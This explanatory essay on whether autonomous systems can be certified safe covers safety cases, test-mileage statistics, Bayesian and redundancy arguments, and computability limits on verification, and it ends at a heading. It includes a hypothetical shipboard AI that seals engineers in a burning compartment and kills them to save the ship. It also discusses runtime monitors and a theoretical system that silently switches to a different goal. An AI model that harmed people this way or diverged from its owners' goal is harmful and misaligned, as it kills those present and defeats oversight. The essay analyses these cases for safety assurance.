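# Whether Every Autonomous System Can Be Certified as Safe, and How to Decide Whether a Capability Needs Autonomy

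## What certification asks for and what autonomy changes

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects its own actions, without a person's decision, in situations its designers did not list individually. Examples include driverless taxis, some drones and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Where such a system could kill or injure people, it usually needs certification, which is a formal decision by an authorised body that the assurance offered for the system is enough for a stated use. Aircraft, trains and weapons have gone through certification for decades, and its methods were developed for machines whose behaviour the designers could write down in advance.

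Autonomous systems fit those methods badly, and some engineers doubt that better methods will make all of them certifiable. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a study of safety approval in the British Royal Navy, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2024) concluded that some autonomous systems will never be certified. They also asked whether a given capability needs autonomy at all.

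### Claims, evidence and the gap between them

A developer who wants approval presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The evidence may include test results, mathematical proofs, analyses of what happens when parts fail, and records of earlier service. Assurance is justified confidence, based on the safety case, that the system meets its safety requirements. Sometimes the use requires more confidence than the available evidence and methods can provide, and this shortfall is called the assurance gap.

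The size of the gap depends on the use as much as on the machine. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that might be physically identical in a factory and in a retirement home, yet face different hazards in each. A safety case therefore specifies an operational design domain, the conditions (such as place, weather, speed and traffic) in which the system is meant to work. Approval for a driverless taxi on dry city streets does not cover the same taxi in snow.

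"Is it safe?" is therefore too loose a question for a certifier. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal about the Chinese word that covers both safety and security, breaks it into narrower ones: which claim, within which system boundary, against which class of risk, and on what evidence. A refusal to certify is a judgement on the evidence for a claim, and doesn't establish how often the machine would hurt someone. Calling the machine unsafe also takes evidence, such as a rate of dangerous failures above the accepted limit or a known, uncontrolled hazard. Without enough evidence for either conclusion, the correct description is "not shown to be safe". Such a system may be very safe, or it may be dangerous in a way nobody has yet encountered. A year without accidents does little to rule out that danger if the accidents are rare.

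### Manual, automatic, automated, autonomous

Spayne and colleagues found that most of the people they interviewed in defence and industry confused automation with autonomy. They distinguish the two with the example of a fire on a ship. In the manual case, a sailor sees the fire, shouts and picks up an extinguisher. In the automatic case, smoke reaches a detector, which sets off an alarm, so one change in the surroundings triggers one electromechanical process.

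An automated system combines several sensors through a table that its designers wrote in advance. Heat without smoke produces a warning to investigate, smoke without heat produces an alarm, and both together produce an alarm and a spray. The table fixes the response to each defined combination of inputs, so an inspector can go through it row by row.

The autonomous case is a hypothetical warship with an artificial intelligence (AI) model at the centre of its management system. The model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training data, here millions of human examples, rather than written rules. It receives data on the crew's whereabouts, the machinery, the fuel tanks, the ship's task and enemy activity. A fire breaks out in a machinery space with engineers inside. The maintenance logs record a small leak at a nearby fuel sampling valve, which the crew has been managing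 with rags and buckets. The model estimates that the engineers can neither fight the fire effectively nor leave before it spreads to the valve. It seals the compartment with the engineers inside and releases a gas that removes the oxygen, which kills them but prevents a larger catastrophe on the ship.

No row in any table corresponds to that decision. A human chief engineer might have made a different one, and the model might have produced a different one with slightly different inputs. Spayne and colleagues add that somebody may have to justify the result in court.

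Much of older safety engineering relies on a safe state, which is a harmless condition that the system can enter at any time. A train can do this by stopping. The burning ship is an extreme example, but it has no safe state, because sealing the compartment kills the engineers and leaving it open may lose the ship. A runtime monitor, which is a separate and usually simpler mechanism that watches a system in use and intervenes when it leaves set limits, would not solve the problem either. A monitor with the single rule "never seal an occupied compartment" would be easy to check, but in this case following the rule might kill everyone on board.

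The meaning of "autonomous" varies widely. The Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022), in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, deliberately left the word undefined and worked from examples. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the UK Parliament, pointed out that the British government's definition requires a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Perhaps no present weapon meets that definition, though some would meet a broader one. McDermid and colleagues start from independence of human control, so they count the Docklands Light Railway in London, where physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. If the test is whether the designers listed the situations beforehand, the railway is much closer to automation. Its good safety record is therefore weak evidence about the safety of autonomous cars or warships.

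McDermid and colleagues distinguish the railway from newer systems, which operate in complex, only partly observable surroundings and have goals that people can only partly state. A person told to drive from York to London works out the details on the way, but when a machine drives, it has to make those decisions.

Scales of automation mostly record how much work the human has left, so they do not remove the difficulty. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, adopted the standards body SAE International's scale of 0 to 5 in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016). At Level 3 the car drives and watches the road in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody needs to take over as long as the car stays within stated conditions, and at Level 5 those conditions no longer apply. Spayne and colleagues prefer to treat autonomy as a state that an operator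 can turn up or down during a voyage. To be approved, the same ship may therefore need one kind of assurance when a crew is at the controls and another when the crew is gone.

### The inspection certificate and the driving licence

Conventional approval assesses the machine and its operator separately. A British car needs an MOT certificate, which it gets by passing a roadworthiness inspection that covers parts such as the brake pads. Its driver needs a driving licence, and the driving examiner judges behaviour such as whether the driver will brake for a child. In the United States, federal law covers the vehicle and the states license drivers.

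The Royal Navy works the same way. Equipment authorities argue in a safety case that a ship or weapon is "safe to operate", and the Naval Authority certifies it. Training authorities make sure that people can "operate safely", and the commanding officer brings the two together. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the division with a handgun. Certificates cover its design, calibration and maintenance, while the soldier's training covers the judgement of how and when to pull the trigger. The certificates can leave out whom to shoot because a qualified person will decide that.

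Once software in the weapon makes that judgement, neither office can do its half of the job. Training authorities know how to teach and examine people, but they lack the data scientists needed to validate a model's training data. Equipment authorities normally grade software by integrity level, but Spayne and colleagues argue that this grading does not work for the unpredictable decisions of learned components. They propose adding a third approval, "safe to operate itself safely". The two existing approvals remain necessary because an autonomous ship still has pumps and wiring, and people still have to maintain it and step in during emergencies.

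Road regulators have been moving in this direction for a decade. In its 2016 policy, NHTSA expected the regulation of vehicle equipment to increasingly involve something like "licensing" a non-human driver. The same year, the agency told Google that, for its design, it would interpret "driver" as the self-driving system and not any of the occupants, as eWeek reported in *Google's AI System Is the 'Driver' in Self-Driving Cars, NHTSA Rules*. Great Britain has gone further by putting a test into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle first needs type approval, which covers technical standards, and then has to satisfy a "self-driving test" of whether it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK Department for Transport consultation on the principles behind that test, describes how two government agencies applied the framework that driving examiners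 use to assess people to the behaviour of vehicles.

Licensing the car instead of the driver is sensible, but it assumes that a driving test can be as informative about software as it is about a person. A test samples only a short stretch of driving. The examiner can generalise from it because the candidate shares eyesight, common sense and a wish to stay alive with other drivers. The examiner can't assume that software has any of these. According to McDermid and colleagues, the most fundamental challenge in assuring autonomous systems is that they make decisions without the understanding of the world that people acquire as they grow up. A learned component could therefore handle every situation in the test and then fail in one that no human would find hard.

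### How much risk is acceptable

Certification does not require zero risk, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. One way is to set a target failure rate, the highest rate of dangerous failures that the approving body will accept per hour, per mile or per demand on the system. A numerical target is clear, and the same number can be applied to people and machines. But the developer then has to show that the system meets the target, which for rare failures takes a very large amount of operation.

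Comparing a system with a competent human avoids stating a number, but it is difficult to choose which human. The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on three possible standards for self-driving vehicles: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, and the average driver, whom the vehicle would have to be safer than overall. Respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed on which standard to use. When the government later proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one.

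The department's 2026 draft keeps the standard, which is already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). The standard is stricter than average driving, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reported that the consultation would close on 9 September 2026 and that, subject to its outcome, the final statement would go to Parliament in 2027.

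The meaning of "careful and competent" is less settled for a machine. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on proficiency, under which the machine must drive as well as someone who qualifies to begin training as a driving examiner. The British draft relies on behaviours such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the road. In *Automated vehicles*, the department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles collectively will be as safe as those drivers. This reasoning needs more support, because the department also accepts that automated vehicles differ from people and may introduce different risks. A list of good human habits is a poor way to find failures that humans do not have.

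British safety practice also requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A developer or operator must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would require money, time and trouble far out of proportion to its benefit. In the armed forces, named duty holders are responsible for the remaining risk, and a greater danger to life must be accepted by a more senior duty holder. Spayne and colleagues think that autonomous systems will struggle to reach an acceptable ALARP level because nobody can hold a machine to account as they would a person. That concern is fair, but accountability is separate from the level of risk, since a machine that can't be held to account may still fail less often than a sailor.

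All these approaches can treat safety as a single quantity, and some specialists object to that. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, report a proposal by Koopman and Widen to define the safety of autonomous systems as satisfying a set of constraints. One constraint would be sufficient risk reduction, and others would be legal, ethical and social. Under this definition, a vehicle fleet that lowered total deaths but shifted danger onto cyclists could still fail. The British draft includes a similar principle against any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users.

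### Four senses of "cannot be certified"

The statement that a system "cannot be certified" has at least four meanings, and they call for different responses.

Saying that a system cannot be certified may mean that the required property is impossible to prove. For example, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) contains a theorem that no single procedure can take any program from a broad class and always finish with a correct verdict on whether the program will stay safe forever. The theorem is narrow in scope. Under its assumptions, simulation can check any fixed, finite period, and it does not rule out a proof for one particular program.

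The evidence may also be unavailable before use. The Department for Transport considered a numerical target for self-driving vehicles, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out because it judged British trials too small to show with statistical significance, in the short to medium term, whether vehicles meet such a target. Collision figures also become available only after the minister has had to decide, so a maker could not show in time that its vehicle meets the target, even if it does.

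A third possibility is that no accepted method exists yet. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that AI regulations in several jurisdictions presume verification methods that only partly exist, and that people treat the substitutes as more conclusive than they are. New research could remove this kind of obstacle.

Finally, certification may be possible but cost more than it is worth. Spayne and colleagues argue that managing the risks of an autonomous system, and curating and validating its training data, cost far more than the manual or automated systems already in service. If a trained crew and a conventional spray system can deal with a fire on a ship, few navies will pay for an autonomous system. That could change if the price fell or if no crew could survive the task.

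Each meaning requires a different kind of evidence. Theorems are relevant to what is impossible to prove, and calculations about failure-free operation are relevant to what developers can show before use. Experiments, engineering studies and the decisions of approval bodies provide useful evidence about missing methods. Evidence about cost comes from comparing the autonomous system with a person, remote control or ordinary automation.

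Spayne and colleagues use "never" in several of these senses. They cite the high cost and the lack of a suitable authority, both of which can change. They also argue that "full safety assurances are unattainable" because responses to novel situations are unpredictable. This reason is the least likely to change, but by their own comparison it also applies to human operators, whom navies and licensing offices approve every day. Those bodies require only enough assurance for a stated use, and whether an autonomous system can provide that depends on the system and the use.

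## How much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

The most direct evidence that a system meets a target failure rate is a long period of operation without a dangerous failure. The required length can be found with a short calculation, and for the lowest targets it is hundreds of thousands of years. Much of the argument that some autonomous systems cannot be certified before use depends on this result.

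### The rule of three

If a system's dangerous failures are independent and occur at a constant average rate r, the chance that it runs for a time t without one is e^(−rt). To claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below r, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system with rate r would complete it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 0.05 gives t = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once per 1,000 hours on average, a system has to run for about 3,000 hours without one.

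Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of failure-free running, or about 342,000 years for a single unit. Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to road deaths in a study for the RAND Corporation. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless car would need about 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe. More frequent events need less testing. Burton and colleagues (2026) use a German figure of one collision per 3.85 million km and calculate that 11.6 million km without a collision would be needed.

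Here, 95% confidence means that a bad system has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that a system which passes is 95% likely to be good. Good systems can also fail. A system with half the permitted failure rate would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would still fail about one test in four. A developer therefore needs a large safety margin to have a reasonable chance of passing.

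A lower confidence level shortens the test. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards from the limits of a vehicle's sensors and software, contains a worked example with 67% confidence. At 67% the multiplier is about 1.1 instead of 3, and at 99% it is 4.6. The standard does not prescribe a level, but Betschinske and colleagues warn that lowering it without a good justification could look like negligence.

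Using more units also shortens the calendar time. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, participants considered a calculation that 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. One objected that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would need only 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size would already be in general use, so its passengers and everyone else on the road would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected.

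### Growth models and redundant versions

Programmers normally fix a program when it fails, so its failure rate should fall over time. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and predicts the rate after the latest fix. That prediction would spare the developer a long test of the final version. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out what such a model would achieve for software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions.

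Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. The first program failed on 98% of inputs after one bug was removed and on 0.08% after six. At ten inputs per second, the target allowed about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. They extended the fitted curve to that rate and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the curve holds at failure rates where nobody has any data.

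Growth models also cannot show that an update has made a car much worse until the next failure, which matters when software is constantly revised. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted several growth models to 51 months of disengagements by cars of the driverless taxi company Waymo. A disengagement occurs when control passes from the software to the human test driver. After a correction for past errors, most of the models predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Such predictions are useful for planning tests, but they are no basis for a safety decision, because the latest update may have broken the trend.

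Redundancy is a more promising approach. Three teams each write a version of a program, and the system uses the output that the majority agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same input about 3 times in a trillion. At one input per second, the system's chance of failing in an hour is then about 1 in 100 million. Testers can establish a rate of one in a million for each version, so it seems they could support the much lower figure for the system with little extra testing.

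The reliability of the voting system depends on whether its versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculated that, without assuming independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. The system fails whenever two versions fail together, so the rate of joint failures must be no higher than the target failure rate for the whole system. Measuring that rate directly takes as much testing as the redundancy was meant to avoid. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence would make joint failures roughly as rare as one in 10 billion hours. If they actually occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not produce one, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

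Separate power supplies and casings make independent failures plausible for hardware that wears out. But programmers working from the same specification can make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, and joint failures were much more common than independence predicted. Butler and Finelli pointed out that such experiments can refute independence for fairly unreliable programs but can never establish it for extremely reliable ones, because those produce no joint failures to count.

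They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run one every tenth of a second, testing to the same target of one failure in a billion missions takes 1.3 years. The exception doesn't cover cars or aircraft flight controls, which receive many inputs every second. The tester also needs a way to check that each answer is right, which may take longer than running the program.

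### What the critics concluded twenty years later

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the same case using a wider range of evidence. They considered testing, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice, and found that each could support dependability claims only up to a limit. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these still fell short of what some real applications required, often by several orders of magnitude.

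About twenty years after their paper, Littlewood and Strigini judged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that its basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt had become whether the simulator, and the mechanism that marks each answer right or wrong, could be trusted. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and that of the EPR, a newer reactor proposed for Britain, needed 10⁻⁹.

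They also said they had set no fixed limit on how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, although other authors had often credited them with one. They thought it would be absurd to apply the same limit to every system, since a nuclear protection system may consist of a few lines of code, while air traffic control involves many interacting layers of software. The failure rate an engineer can demonstrate depends on the design, the evidence that can be collected about it, and what is already known about similar systems.

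This weakens any general claim that autonomous systems cannot be certified, but it doesn't reduce the evidence needed to certify a particular system. Where the evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini saw three options: deploy the system with limited confidence, keep it out of use, or openly accept a less strict requirement, at least at first. Accepting a weaker requirement is a social and political decision about risk, and they objected to presenting it as a technical finding.

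### Counting what engineers know before the test

The rule of three leaves out what engineers knew about the system before the test, which Bayesian statistics can include. An assessor begins with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that statisticians usually regard as uninformative, the necessary operation falls from 3/r to about 1.9/r, although nobody has learned anything more about the system. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian methods does not in itself justify a shorter test.

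Conservative Bayesian inference is designed to avoid this kind of unearned optimism. Zhao and colleagues extended it in their 2019 paper to tests in which failures occur, and developed it further in Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor does not have to supply a full prior, only three inputs:

- ε, the engineering goal, which is the failure rate the developers aimed for;
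- θ, the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the vehicle meets that goal;
- a floor below which the rate cannot credibly go, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is.

Many different priors fit those inputs. The theorem identifies the one that gives the least support to the claim. That worst case puts all the probability on two failure rates, with θ on a rate that meets the goal and the remainder on a rate just worse than the one claimed. If the test produces no failures, the number of miles needed for confidence c that the rate is below p is approximately

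n = ln[c(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − c))] / (p − ε)

Suppose the claim is that a car has no more fatalities per mile than human drivers, and the engineering goal is one-hundredth of the human rate. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal, the formula gives 69 million fatality-free miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it gives 476 million.

So the saving in test miles comes from the assessor's prior confidence, which needs its own justification. An assessor who starts out 95% confident in the claim needs no test miles. The assessor must also be 90% sure, before testing begins, of something much stronger than the claim, namely that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Showing that by road testing alone would take about 27.5 billion miles.

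Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a safety subsystem with no learned components, such as a simple mechanism for stopping the car. Engineers could verify it by conventional methods, then check how many similarly verified systems later turned out to be fault-free. The idea is sound but relies on poor data. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. A stopping mechanism must also detect when to stop, which may be as hard as driving. In the 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from autonomous vehicles.

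The method is more convincing for modest targets. Suppose an inspection robot on an offshore rig is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, and its developers are 90% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 miles. It then needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. Ordinary engineering evidence can support that level of prior confidence.

### Testing the parts of a redundant design

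Car makers have revived the argument from redundancy and applied it to sensors. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They want to avoid what they call the "approval trap", in which a maker builds the whole car before finding that only an enormous road test could show it to be safe.

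Their example uses a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the camera never misses the pedestrian, the radar misses once and the lidar misses twice. A standard Bayesian estimate, which adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials, gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

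Butler and Finelli's objection applies to this example. Suppose that a shared cause makes two sensors fail together once in 10,000 encounters. The true failure probability is then about ten times the estimate, yet a trial of 1,000 encounters would miss the shared cause 90% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that joint failures happen less than once in 100,000 encounters takes 300,000 encounters, which cancels the reduction in testing.

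Werling and colleagues acknowledge this and call the independent case a first analysis. They note that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background, and that rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. Their framework involves looking for such common causes, staging the difficult scenarios on a test track and including the dependence in a simulation of the whole system. They accept that using different types of sensor reduces the influence of shared factors without eliminating it. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) likewise found that correlation between subsystems reduces the saving, and that proving the correlation is low requires additional data.

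A factor of 100 is therefore believable to the extent that engineers can list the common causes. Listing them is more realistic for slow motorway traffic with no pedestrians or junctions than for a city centre. It is least realistic for situations that nobody anticipated, and handling those situations is the reason for building an autonomous system.

### Near misses and extreme value theory

Testers can also count an event that happens more often than the accident. An emergency braking system that brakes for no reason may cause a rear-end collision, but usually doesn't. If only one false braking in 100 leads to a collision, the acceptable rate of false braking is 100 times the acceptable rate of collisions, and the test becomes 100 times shorter. But the tester has to know the one-in-100 figure. Betschinske and colleagues point out that such figures can depend on the system under test, so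 data from older cars may not apply.

Extreme value theory also uses the severity of near misses. A tester records the shortest time to collision in every encounter, keeps those below some threshold, and fits a curve to them. A crash is the point at which the time reaches zero, so the curve estimates the crash probability even if no crash has happened. Under fairly general conditions, the chance that an encounter beyond the threshold passes it by more than y is about (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ its shape.

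The estimate is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose a crash lies 10σ beyond the threshold. If ξ is 0, about one near miss in 22,000 becomes a crash. If ξ is 0.1, one in 1,024 does, and if ξ is −0.1, a crash is impossible. With 100 near misses, the typical statistical error in ξ is about 0.1.

A larger sample would reduce that error, but it would not help with crashes that have no near misses leading up to them. Werling and colleagues distinguish gradual errors, such as detecting an obstacle a little late, from outright failures, such as not detecting the obstacle and hitting it at full speed. A car that brakes smoothly for every object it detects will have few near misses until it fails to detect one. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing road testing and found none that could fully replace it. They rate the near-miss method well for its measurable saving, but rate its validity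 anywhere from poor to good depending on how testers use it.

### After a failure, an update or a move

The rule of three assumes that the tester planned for zero failures and saw none. If one occurs, the system has failed the test, and the tester can't drive further to make up for it, because that would give a bad system a second chance to pass by luck. A plan that allows one failure from the beginning needs 4.7/r, which for road deaths is about 435 million miles. Sequential tests let the tester continue after a failure under rules set beforehand, but they lower the minimum distance only if the tester accepts a high chance of rejecting a good system.

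Under conservative Bayesian inference, a failure increases the required test mileage even more. Zhao and colleagues calculate the miles needed to support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a little over a third of the human rate, when one death occurs during testing. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method with 90% prior confidence requires 3.88 billion. The method's worst case assumes that any car that meets the goal is almost perfect, so a single death is strong evidence that the tested car does not meet it.

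Strictly, a software update creates a different system with no record, so the old version's miles don't count. Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose a compromise in which the assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has completed the 69 million miles needed in the earlier example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% about 170 million.

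The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch, because the old version's assessment started with a direct 90% prior that it met the engineering goal, whereas the new version's rests only on a comparison with its predecessor. The same mathematics applies to a move to another city, where the assessor must judge whether the roads are at least as easy. Developers often retrain learned components, and even a small change can alter behaviour unexpectedly, so 99% confidence after an update needs its own evidence.

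### Which targets are within reach before use

The table applies the rule of three to a test fleet of 100 units that run continuously with no software changes. The road figures assume an average speed of 25 miles (40 km) per hour.

| Target | Failure-free operation for 95% confidence | Time for 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 billion hours | about 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁷ failures per hour | 30 million hours | about 34 years |
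| US road deaths, 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | about 13 years |
| 10⁻⁵ failures per hour | 300,000 hours | about 4 months |
| German collisions, one per 3.85 million km | 11.6 million km | about 4 months |
| 10⁻³ failures per hour | 3,000 hours | about 30 hours |

No one can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour or lower before use for any system that works continuously in real time. No developer could afford a large enough test fleet, and the methods that promise to shorten the testing depend on assumptions that would take just as long to check. Demonstrating that a system matches human drivers on fatalities is also impractical, because no developer will leave its software unchanged for the 13 years the test would take. Waymo reports more than 220 million driverless miles (Waymo, 2026), which approaches the necessary distance, but it reached that total only after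 years of carrying passengers.

Targets of around 10⁻⁵ per hour and the collision figure are both achievable if the developer freezes the software for a few months and tests it in the conditions of actual use. A system that acts only on rare demands can meet stricter targets if engineers can simulate those demands faithfully. A target of one failure in 10,000 demands requires 30,000 simulated demands without a failure.

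For the stricter targets, a system "cannot be certified" from operation alone, in the sense that the evidence is unavailable before use. A developer who wants to claim more has to show something about how the system works inside, most ambitiously by mathematical proof.

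## What can be proved about an autonomous system

A proof can cover every case, including those too rare to appear in testing. If engineers could prove that a flight controller never takes a dangerous action, they would not need 342,000 years of failure-free operation to show that it is safe. Some of the strongest claims that autonomous systems cannot be certified rest on theorems about the limits of proof, but those theorems rule out less than people often suppose.

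### The halting problem and the 2026 theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten finishes, while one that keeps adding 1 until it reaches a negative number never does. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly reports, for any program and input, whether the program will finish.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then loops forever if the procedure predicts that it will finish and stops if the procedure predicts that it won't. Either prediction would be wrong. Running a program and waiting doesn't solve the problem, because a program that is still going after a year may finish the next day.

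The theorem in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, from October 2026, turns this into a limit on safety checks. It concerns deterministic systems with a finite description, unlimited memory and no end to their running time. A system counts as safe if it keeps to the goal its owners set at every step, forever. The proof takes any program P and builds a system around it:

1. The system starts in a good mode, in which it follows the owners' goal.
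2. At each step it simulates one more instruction of P.
3. If P finishes, the system switches permanently to a bad mode and follows a different goal.
4. As long as P keeps running, the system stays in the good mode.

This system is safe if and only if P never halts. A procedure that could always correctly decide whether such systems are safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Several checking programs working together cannot decide this either, because a single program could simulate them all.

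### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about a procedure that handles every system in the class, always finishes and never makes a mistake. An approving body can manage with a procedure that sometimes answers "unknown", and approve only the systems that come with a proof. It will then turn away some safe systems as "not shown to be safe", as certifiers already do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states more generally that no universal procedure can be infallible, complete and tractable. Certification can resolve this trade-off by giving up completeness, which is the ability to recognise every safe system.

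A fixed checker that never approves an unsafe system will fail to certify some safe ones. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that every such checker has a complexity threshold, above which it cannot certify cases that comply with the policy. A case's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The existence of a threshold doesn't mean that a braking controller exceeds it, and a developer can look for a stronger checker.

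Designers can also build systems that the theorem doesn't cover. Its construction needs unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A system with fixed memory has a finite number of states, so a procedure could in principle examine them all, but in practice there may be far too many. A hundred bits of memory allow about 10³⁰ states, and checking them all at a billion states per second would take 40 trillion years.

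Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, studied agents that couple a language model to a general computing device. Without limits on context, values and running time, no algorithm can always predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If these are limited, the question becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems. These are worst-case results. A controller designed to be checked, such as an automated ship's table of fire responses, can be easy to verify.

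Another way around the theorem is to add a controller that changes what the system does later. Suppose a separate filter in the theorem's construction lets only the good mode's action through. An inspector can then certify the system's actions without knowing whether P ever finishes. The filter is a runtime monitor, and it works here because a simple rule separates good actions from bad ones, which was not the case on the burning ship.

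A given system may still be possible to judge, even though no procedure can judge every system. For example, it is easy to prove that the countdown program finishes. Some safe systems cannot be proved safe from a given set of axioms, but they are peculiar. Gödel showed that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An engineer could build a controller that searches for a contradiction in those axioms and turns dangerous if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the controller is safe forever, but nobody can prove this from those axioms. There is no reason to build brakes this way, and an approving body can insist on a design that allows a proof.

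The computability argument doesn't show that a particular car or ship can never be certified. It also assumes a fixed environment, which leaves out much of what makes autonomy difficult. A car drives through surroundings that nobody has described in advance, and it usually perceives them through a neural network.

### Proving a property of a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose coefficients, or parameters, come from training. To verify one, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, then tries to prove that none of those inputs produces an unsafe output. The most common property to verify is local robustness. An image classifier is locally robust at a photograph it labels correctly if the label stays the same however the pixels change, as long as each pixel changes by no more than a small amount ε.

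Testing can't settle this, because there are far too many permitted changes to try. The network's structure also makes a proof hard. Many networks consist of units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit has two modes. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 10⁹⁰. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that the running time of every known method explodes in the worst case. Tools for large networks can therefore usually return "unknown" as an answer.

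A toy example shows how these tools work. A network takes a number x between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise, another outputs −x if x is negative and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two. Its output never exceeds 1, and the task is to prove that it stays below 1.5. A tool that bounds each unit separately finds that each can reach 1, so the sum might reach 2, and the tool returns "unknown". It then splits the inputs at zero. In each half, one of the units always outputs zero, so the bound falls to 1, which completes the proof. Real tools keep splitting as long as time allows.

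### How large a network the tools can handle

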